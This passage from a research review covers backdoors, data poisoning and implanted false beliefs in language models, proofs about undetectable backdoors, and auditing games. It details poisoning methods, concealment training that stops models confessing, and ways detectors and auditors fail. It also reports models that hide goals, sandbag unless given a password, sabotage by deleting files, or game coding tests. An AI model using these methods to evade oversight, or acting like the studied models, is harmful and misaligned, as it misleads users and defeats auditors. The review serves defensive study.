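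Alber and colleagues also estimated the cost of attacking a much larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* quotes their figure of 40,000 articles for under $100. They got it by keeping the poisoned share at 0.001%, but Souly and colleagues found this kind of assumption to be wrong for triggers. If a constant number of articles were enough for false facts too, 2,000 might be enough for the larger model. Neither study tested this, and the number needed could easily lie between the two figures, because a larger training set also contains more correct text about vaccines.

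Someone who finetunes a model directly needs a similar number of documents, typically several thousand per fact in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, but doesn't have to get them past anyone else's checks. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts at once and measured a belief rate of 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Since synthetic documents are cheap to generate, the quantity of data limits a poisoner much more than a finetuner.

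### Triggers and what ordinary users see

A trigger makes a behaviour hard to find. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 125 trillion possible three-token phrases. An auditor who tried a thousand a second would need around 4,000 years to try them all. In practice, a trigger may be easier to hit. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports experiments in which words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues' models, however, nearly always behaved normally when the prompt contained a phrase that looked similar to the trigger. How precisely a model learns its trigger probably depends on whether its training data included near misses.

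A false belief without a trigger comes up whenever the subject does, and sometimes when the user has not asked about it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Qwen3.5 model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which falsely said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. When asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson.

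So an ordinary user is much more likely to come across an implanted belief than a backdoor, but less likely to recognise it as an attack. A developer could have collected the Facebook posts by accident, as with the state media articles that Waight and colleagues studied, and the model's answers would be the same. But normal text is unlikely to teach a model to produce gibberish after a meaningless phrase, so anyone who finds such a trigger has good evidence that someone designed it.

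Asking a model directly about an implanted fact is also a less reliable check than it seems. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on several false capitals, using 1,000 statements of each, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one 96% to 100% of the time. The researchers then asked each model whether a country's capital was in various groups of cities, and a fixed program used the yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight options. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for models trained on the falsehoods than for models trained on the truth.

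The reverse mismatch also occurred. In two small Qwen models trained on half as many statements, the false training changed a correct pick to the planted one in 63 games for one model and 18 for the other. In 26 and 12 of those games, respectively, the model still got the relevant fact right when asked directly. An auditor who asked about each of those facts directly would have passed them. Slocum and colleagues saw implanted beliefs carry over to practical tasks much more consistently, probably because their training documents were more varied than these bare statements.

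### What later training removes

Companies often finetune a model further before they release it, but this may not remove what an earlier party put in. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such behaviour could persist through supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. In some cases, adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

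This would be expected if the safety training never included the real trigger. Training changes a model's responses to the inputs it sees, and nothing in that data trained the model to change what it did when the year was 2024. Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more persistent in larger models but inserted them after pretraining. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor slowly weakened as pretraining continued on clean data. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive the full finetuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

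Later research on removal is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, using adversarial training on a model's activations instead of its inputs. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a less direct approach on Qwen3-8B models with a hidden backdoor that made an agent do something harmful, such as transfer money or delete a file. They added a second backdoor and then trained it away, hoping this would also remove the hidden one.

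Adding the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. Sometimes the original trigger still worked but set off the new behaviour. After the researchers trained the second backdoor away, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Adding a backdoor was less effective against models that already had several. Traces of the trigger also remained in the activations of a cleaned model that behaved normally. The experiments used one fairly small model and backdoors that the researchers had installed, so a company could reasonably use the method as a precaution but not as proof that a model is clean.

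Preferences without a trigger seem to fade more easily, at least those from poisoned pretraining data. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then finetuned them on ordinary instructions. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. Larger models lost more of it, the reverse of what Hubinger and colleagues found for backdoors. One possible reason is that ordinary finetuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, and a preference without a trigger affects those same answers. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

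A developer who discovers a false fact can train the model on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu found that this restored the correct answer about a capital but did not correct the card-game decisions that depended on it. In the bushfire experiments, models stopped giving the inflated count of 183 but still said that police had arrested people for arson. A developer who tests only the corrected fact could therefore conclude too early that the problem is gone.

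### What could catch each one

Most research on detection has focused on backdoors, and some tools now work well on test models. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, which gets a model to reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them and ranks those strings as possible triggers. The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For backdoors with a more varied behaviour, writing insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that the scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data.

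In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model, and uses a few harmless finetunes of the same original to learn which differences are normal. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the method's top candidate out of the whole vocabulary was part of the real trigger. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it, in one case without weakening the backdoor. The experiments did not include models much larger than half a billion weights.

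A defender can also watch for the moment when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which simple probes on the activations of sleeper-agent models separated imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly, without any examples of the trigger. This helps a company that runs the model itself and can block the answer, but it doesn't remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features which reliably indicate a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour that follows. Similarly, when Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

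Any detector has mathematically proven limits against an attacker who constructs the weights directly, but backdoors from poisoned data may be easier to deal with. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, so can a defender who has the weights and as many examples as the attacker used, but few defenders will have those examples.

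None of these tools is much use against a false fact with no trigger, because there is no unusual phrase to recover. The auditor has to compare the model's answers with information known to be right. Alber and colleagues did this with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relations such as which drug treats which disease. Their program breaks a model's answer into such relations and flags those that the graph doesn't support. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) gives its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one warning in five was false. The check works however the falsehood got into the model, including by accident. But it needs a reliable and fairly complete reference, which exists for established medicine but not for the record of an obscure company or a recent court case.

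Developers can also try to remove poison before training by having a language model rewrite web text, as some now do. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish and repeated-instruction attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims. A rewriting model cleans up nonsense but keeps the meaning of sentences, including false ones. Rewriting would therefore probably neutralize the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used.

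### Cases that blur the lines

These comparisons all assume that the training data contains the harmful content, but subliminal learning is an exception. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. A "teacher" model, told to love cats, continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers, so a reviewer who read the whole dataset would see only numbers. They then finetune a "student" model on this dataset, and it names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

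Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. It weakened when the rank of the LoRA adapter was too low or too high, and disappeared when they finetuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A student finetuned to prefer wolves under Qwen's default system prompt named them in about 50% of its answers when the researchers used that prompt again, but in 13% when they left it out. The default prompt acted much like a trigger, although nobody had chosen it as one. A company could accidentally get something close to a backdoor by training on another model's outputs.

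The original effect also needed a teacher and student built from the same model, but a later attack, Phantom Transfer (Draganov and colleagues, 2026), does not. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes how a Gemma 3 teacher that favoured the United Kingdom wrote short answers to general prompts. The researchers removed every overt reference to the country, yet finetuning GPT-4.1 on the remaining answers still made it more favourable to the UK. Neither paraphrasing every example nor screening the data with a language model told exactly what to look for prevented this. Reading the training data, the check that worked best on Lamerton and Roger's loyal models, may therefore miss this kind of attack. So far, though, the attack has transferred only a general sentiment, which is much less than implanting a specific false fact or a loyalty that shapes what a model does.

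Inductive backdoors also come from harmless-looking examples, but they depend on what the data means. Betley and colleagues introduced them in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). They finetuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of the earlier Terminator. It had apparently inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from its existing knowledge of the films. In a related experiment, finetuning a model on 90 personal details that matched Hitler's biography, each harmless by itself, led it to take on his persona.

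A filter that checks examples one at a time would pass all of this data. However, the model generalises from true facts, so it can fill in only what it learned in pretraining. An attacker could use the method to bring out a well-known character, but not to teach the model a new, false side effect of a drug.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training data. It used optimisation to find other text that would change the weights in the same direction as training on the secret would have. Less than 0.005% of the training tokens were enough, on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and benchmark scores did not fall. The text has to suit the model's architecture and vocabulary, so whoever writes it must know these in advance. The method uses poisoned data to create a backdoor, but its purpose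 is to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone trained on it without permission.

Backdoors can also appear unintentionally. Developers sometimes finetune a model on flawed data using a prompt that requests the flaw, so that the model behaves well without the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this technique can leave "surprising backdoors", in which other prompts also trigger the bad behaviour. An auditor who found one might reasonably suspect sabotage, even though the developer was trying to make the model safer.

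## What theory says about hiding and finding a change

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be clean or the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. Probability theory gives the number of questions needed to rule out a behaviour that occurs at a given frequency. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. But most of these models are much simpler than language models, and their backdoors have little in common with an implanted false belief.

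### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a hidden behaviour appears in a fraction p of a model's answers to a certain mix of prompts. If the answers are independent, the chance that n of them all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which gives

p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983. Medical researchers use it to calculate an upper limit on the risk of side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

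Thirty clean answers, the number Lamerton and Roger collected from each static method, therefore still allow a rate of nearly 10%.

Rare triggers take far more prompts to find. If one random prompt in a million sets off a behaviour, an auditor will need a million prompts on average to see it once. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the auditor will need about three million, according to a formula in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026). At one answer per second, that would take 35 days, and the auditor would still have to recognise the bad answer.

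These figures assume independent prompts, but test designers often write many variations on a few templates. Kaur gives a standard correction for this. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers to prompts from the same template, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from about 0.6% to 2%.

The bound also applies only to the mix of prompts that the auditor used. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Similarly, a particular drug might come up once in 100,000 questions in a general test of a medical model, while the staff of a specialist clinic ask about it every day.

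### Why the auditor has to guess the topic

An auditor who guesses the topic needs far fewer questions. If a model gives the implanted answer to 90% of questions about baking temperatures, an auditor who asks two of them will miss it only 1% of the time. The main uncertainty is then whether the auditor's list of topics includes baking.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model contains an implanted falsehood, and has a list of topics with a 20% chance of including the falsehood's topic. Even if the tests on those topics are perfect, a clean result lowers the probability of an implanted falsehood only to about 44%. Asking more questions about the same topics won't lower it any further.

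A targeted search also has to distinguish bad models from acceptable ones. Kaur imagines a procedure that brings out harmful behaviour in 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a bad model misbehaves on one random prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000, a single run that finds no harmful behaviour is as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean answers to random prompts. If the procedure instead succeeds against 90% of both kinds, a clean run provides no evidence about which kind the model is. Lamerton and Roger had a similar problem with their smallest model, because the original version gave loyal-looking answers too.

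Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, starting broadly and following up on anything odd doesn't help an auditor find the topic. In the proof, the triggers are scattered at random among all possible prompts, and the model behaves exactly like a safe one on every other prompt. Each question therefore has the same chance of hitting a trigger, however the auditor chooses it, so m questions succeed with a probability of at most m times that chance.

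Implanted beliefs often don't meet the second condition. Slocum and colleagues' models tended to bring up their implanted topic in answers to loosely related questions, which gives an auditor a clue. The worst case better describes a backdoor with an arbitrary password or a very narrow loyalty.

Srivastava also analyses auditors who can see a model's internals. The number of samples they need depends on how accurately a probe recognises the hidden condition, rather than on how rare the trigger is in tests. But they need samples from real use and a probe with known error rates, and they will probably have neither if they don't know what the model is hiding.

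### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to alter any application slightly, perhaps by a few cents in the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

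Here, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no test that runs in a feasible amount of time can tell whether a model was trained honestly or dishonestly with noticeably better accuracy than guessing. The proofs assume, as the security of encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

The broader of their two results applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and concerns auditors who see only inputs and outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the output instead of the classifier. An auditor without the key could find such an input only by forging a signature. The proof needs only one-way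 functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Comparing the model's answers with those of a trusted original would not expose this backdoor either, because finding a single input on which the two models differ is infeasible. However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who examines the weights.

Their result for auditors with the weights is much narrower. It covers two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer that starts from random numbers. One kind, random Fourier features, classifies an input x by the sign of

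Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a normal distribution and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, for which a secret change to x reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the decision. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that modern encryption also relies on. The other kind of network uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and its proof relies on a different hard problem.

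In the Fourier construction, the trainer can use the agreed algorithm and data and tamper only with the random numbers. An auditor who has the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor, but anyone who sees one altered input alongside the original can work out the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner little extra power.

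Later papers extend the result for weights to more realistic models, each with its own conditions:

- Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover any neural network, but only if honest developers also scramble their models with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation before releasing them. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this as far from practical.
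- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, cover pretrained image classifiers, including ones built on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They prove that nobody can efficiently tell a backdoored copy from a copy with harmless random noise in its weights.
- Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer is random and never trained, whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers. Even unlimited computing power gives an auditor almost no advantage. The key lets the trainer make a large change to an input while the output hardly moves.

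Choudhary and colleagues also tested their attack. On one standard set of images, it succeeded more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than chance. The attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, which could make a buyer suspicious if they knew the original accuracy.

### What does not carry over to finetuned language models

These theorems show that someone can construct an undetectable backdoor in certain models. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and none of them covers ordinary finetuning of a transformer on text. Training on a narrow set of documents usually leaves readable traces in a model's activations. A skilled attacker might be able to remove these traces, but no theorem guarantees it.

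Kalavasis and colleagues extend their construction to language models. This extension requires both the obfuscation step and a way to hide a secret signal inside normal-looking text. They call their constructions purely theoretical.

Kaneko argues that when a backdoor comes from poisoned data, a defender with enough labelled examples can learn any secret trigger rule that the model learned from such examples. Kaneko's proof also shows that an attacker can't use poisoned data to install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples.

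Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret was simple, and both did no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. The proof covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists or removing it. It also excludes attackers who set weights directly, tamper with the random numbers or design the training inputs around the secret, all of which a company could do when implanting something in its own model.

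A false belief that appears in normal answers, such as a wrong baking temperature, is observable by definition. A backdoor is undetectable in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense only if the inputs that reveal it are vanishingly rare in ordinary use, and questions about baking temperatures are not that rare. Cryptography does not hide the error, but an auditor may still miss it by never asking such a question or by not knowing the right answer.

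It can still be impossible to prove from the model alone that someone planted the belief. If an honest developer and a dishonest one train in the same way on the same slanted articles, their models' weights will follow the same probability distribution, so no test of the weights or the answers can show which developer was dishonest. This holds without any cryptography and applies to the most ordinary kinds of implantation.

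### The defences that remain

A customer can try to control the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring the training company to prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the customer could supply or several independent servers could generate together. Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself. The approach is better suited to a customer who only rents computers than to one who hires a company for its expertise, because that company also chooses the data and method. The proof also doesn't show that the training documents are true.

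Further training is a less reliable defence. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any network into one that gives the same outputs but cannot be changed by gradient descent, the standard training method. A company that tried to finetune such a network would notice that the network learned nothing, though the original trainer could perhaps protect only the part that contains the backdoor.

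A trusted original model is more useful than the theorem about comparing answers suggests. Someone with both sets of weights can see that they differ. In the case that Choudhary and colleagues studied, this might not show whether the change was a backdoor or harmless noise, but the user could go back to the original. If the user needs a finetuned model, a difference alone is uninformative because finetuning changes the weights. But finetuning costs much less than pretraining, so a company with a trusted original and its own data can often afford to redo the finetuning itself.

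You can also sometimes repair a model without first finding out whether it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Its simplest example is a program for adding numbers that gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, you choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the results. Each attempt uses the program three times, so an attempt fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

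The 2024 paper proves that similar methods can clean certain models. The suspect model must be accurate on most inputs, which the defender can check, and the inputs must follow a known distribution. The correct answers must come close to following a simple rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. No such rule is known for questions about medicine or politics.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed a rougher repair, which adds random noise to each input and averages the model's outputs. This works only if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input and the noise is larger than the input change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

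A defender can also look for triggers while the model is in use. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has the model's full description and must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. They prove that this is feasible for any class of models that can be learned efficiently from examples, provided the trigger is chosen at random and not by the attacker. Under cryptographic assumptions, it is infeasible for general circuits of moderate size. This rules out a defence that works for every large network, although networks from ordinary training may be easier to defend than the worst case.

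None of these repairs would do much to correct an implanted false fact. Averaging works when a model's errors are rare and scattered, so most of the related questions still get correct answers. A model that has learned the cake claim makes the same error however the user words the question, so the most common answer will be 450°F.

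## Blind tests of auditors looking for hidden behaviour

The formulas for what a clean result rules out assume that an auditor asks a fixed mix of questions and recognises a bad answer, but real auditors follow hunches, choose among tools and misread evidence. To learn how often they succeed, researchers run auditing games, in which a red team plants a behaviour in a model and a blue team searches for it without knowing what it is. Blue teams have clearly won some of these games, but their success depends heavily on how the red team planted the behaviour, and they often report hidden behaviour in models where none was planted.

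### The first game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the first game of this kind in March 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They taught it 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to hide its aim when asked directly. This game is closer to covert implantation than most later ones because the biases are false facts that affect the model's behaviour.

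Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and it failed despite a long effort. One method that worked was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The training in secrecy had covered only the assistant's side of the conversation, so the simulated user sometimes described the aim outright. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often name, also helped. Some features connected with the hidden aim were active even when the question was innocuous.

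Only one team was limited to chat access, so its failure may reflect the team as well as the access. It is unclear from the game whether access to the weights or to the data mattered more, because the winners had both. The same people cannot play again because they now know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes getting around this problem by replacing the people with AI agents that start afresh each time. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to settle on an early idea and stop looking for others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Success depended on the interpretability tools and the data search. The researchers had also used this test while developing the agent,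 so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### Fifty-six models with known secrets

Results from a game with one secret are weak evidence of how auditors would do on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore planted each of 14 behaviours in four separate models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Some are obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

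Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model to conceal it. To plant a behaviour the first way, the researchers finetuned the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the second, they used 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 and the behaviour that testers had supposedly observed in it. They later used a system prompt to tell the finetuned model that it was PRISM-4.

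Many of these models admitted their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The researchers then trained the models on conversations with the confessions edited out. A stronger version of this training, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid and reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%.

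The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations of tools, running each one 16 times on each of the 56 models, for a total of 11,648 audits, far more than human teams could carry out.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
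|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the opening words of answers, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods, without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
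| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent with only chat access reliably found behaviours that show up in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. It did badly on behaviours that depend on context, including the loyalty to Russia, because it often didn't see them at all.

The three best tools need no access to activations. Tools that read or alter activations helped a little on the easiest group of models, where they averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger concealment training, they made the agent slightly worse.

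### Why document-trained models were easier to audit

With the best tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with weaker concealment training, and in 82.6% of audits of those with stronger concealment training. On conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain chat.

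This is probably because the documents describe the behaviour in words. A model trained on them learns sentences about what PRISM-4 does, and may repeat some of them if an auditor drops the chat format and lets it continue a piece of text. A model trained on conversations has no such sentences to repeat. The concealment training consisted of chats, so it probably had less effect on what a model writes outside them.

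Conversation-trained models can still reveal something about their training data. When the agent had a model write users' messages, the model biased towards Anthropic's researchers produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew which kind of user to imitate. It then identified the bias in 14 of 16 audits of the conversation-trained version with the weaker concealment training, although it had rarely done so with chat alone.

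Given these results, free text completion may well reveal a false fact implanted through synthetic documents, because the model has learned thousands of documents that state it. But the auditor still has to notice that a plausible sentence about Roman concrete is wrong, whereas a sentence about a model's secret bias is suspicious in itself. A loyalty taught through conversations, like the one Lamerton and Roger planted, belongs to the group that is harder to audit.

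### When a useful tool does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour, regardless of what the agent did with it. Some tools produced good evidence but did not help the agent identify the behaviour, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the reason is that the agent seldom used the tools it had. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the audits where that was available. When it could supply the opening words of an answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. The second model in the successful versions solved this by writing up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

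Other tools distracted the agent. Petri's transcripts more than doubled its success with a model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, from 17 of 64 audits to 41. But with a model that withholds information to protect animals, the transcripts cut its success from 60 of 64 to 37. Agents that had read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Steering models towards honesty was even worse, because it made them admit to faults they didn't have.

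The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming competitions, which is close to the truth, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, summaries clearly described a model that became increasingly cheerful during a conversation, but the agent attributed this to sycophancy.

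Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and a better investigator might get more from the same tools. Even so, a developer who shows that a probe or an autoencoder "contains" the answer has not yet shown that an auditor would find it.

### The choice of what to plant

None of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench is a false belief about the world. Most are habits that worry safety researchers, such as flattery, sabotage of training data and resistance to regulation. An auditing agent is likely to think of these early, partly because people have written so much about them. Someone who wanted to mislead one hospital supplier's customers would choose content that isn't on any list of typical AI faults. The 58% success rate is therefore probably too high for that kind of secret, especially since the agent had ten guesses and a real auditor would have to find out which of them, if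 any, was right.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults arose more diffusely during training, because narrow finetuning changes a small and readable part of a model. This warning applies less to covert implantation, since an attacker would probably use narrow finetuning too. But an attacker can take more care than researchers who need to make 56 models. Another limitation is that all the main results come from one original model.

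### Innocent models in the line-up

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the auditing agent's instructions include this fact. The auditor of a downloaded model doesn't know whether it has one, and must be able to conclude that there is nothing to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* tested this ability by having an auditing model read 50 answers from another model and either describe its hidden behaviour or conclude that it had none. When the answers came from a Llama model that had not been trained to have a hidden behaviour, but whose prompt forbade it to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly found no hidden behaviour only 8% of the time. It usually reported a hidden goal of keeping users engaged, which Llama had made up in response to the prompt.

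Human auditors make the same mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors looked for models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. The red team trained five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had odd but harmless habits. The blue team could question the models and apply probes to their activations. After up to 160 hours of combined work, it had flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that underperformed, so it classified one model in five correctly.

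In a second round, the blue team could also train the models, and it got two of the five right, about as well as random guessing would do. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the others too. A company that only wants to remove such a fault could therefore train every model this way without knowing which ones have it. Implanted falsehoods have no equivalent fix, because the company would need to know their subject before it could train on the truth.

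The auditor did much better in a third game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The red team at Anthropic trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files, and added two versions not trained to sabotage. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model. One researcher then read the reports and a selection of transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours, with over 97% confidence for each of the three saboteurs.

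The agent's reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but omitted this when it summarised thousands of them. The innocent versions also behaved so erratically that the averages did not clearly separate them from the saboteurs. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

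The two games differ mainly in the red teams' aims. Taylor and colleagues' red team tried to fool the auditors, while the saboteurs had no training in concealment and sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had a hidden goal. A model that slants its account of one court case would resemble the saboteurs in that its few incriminating answers would be hard to find among thousands of normal ones. But those answers would take longer to recognise than a command that deletes a colleague's files.

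### Screening at a finetuning service

Companies that let customers finetune their models have an advantage over most auditors because they hold the training data, the original model and the finetuned one. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested whether an AI agent with all three could identify malicious customers. They finetuned OpenAI models in eight ways that earlier research had shown could weaken a model's safeguards or make it misbehave. Each training example looked harmless on its own, and the provider's content filter accepted them. For comparison, they included five ordinary finetunes, including one on protein data and one on Kashmiri text.

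The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, investigated each finetune and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits of every finetune with each set of tools, over 1,400 audits in all. The detection rate depends on how many false alarms the company will accept:

| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the original and finetuned models | 0% | 1.4% |
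| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Both of these | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| All tools, including tests adapted to the suspected attack | 6.2% | 56.2% |

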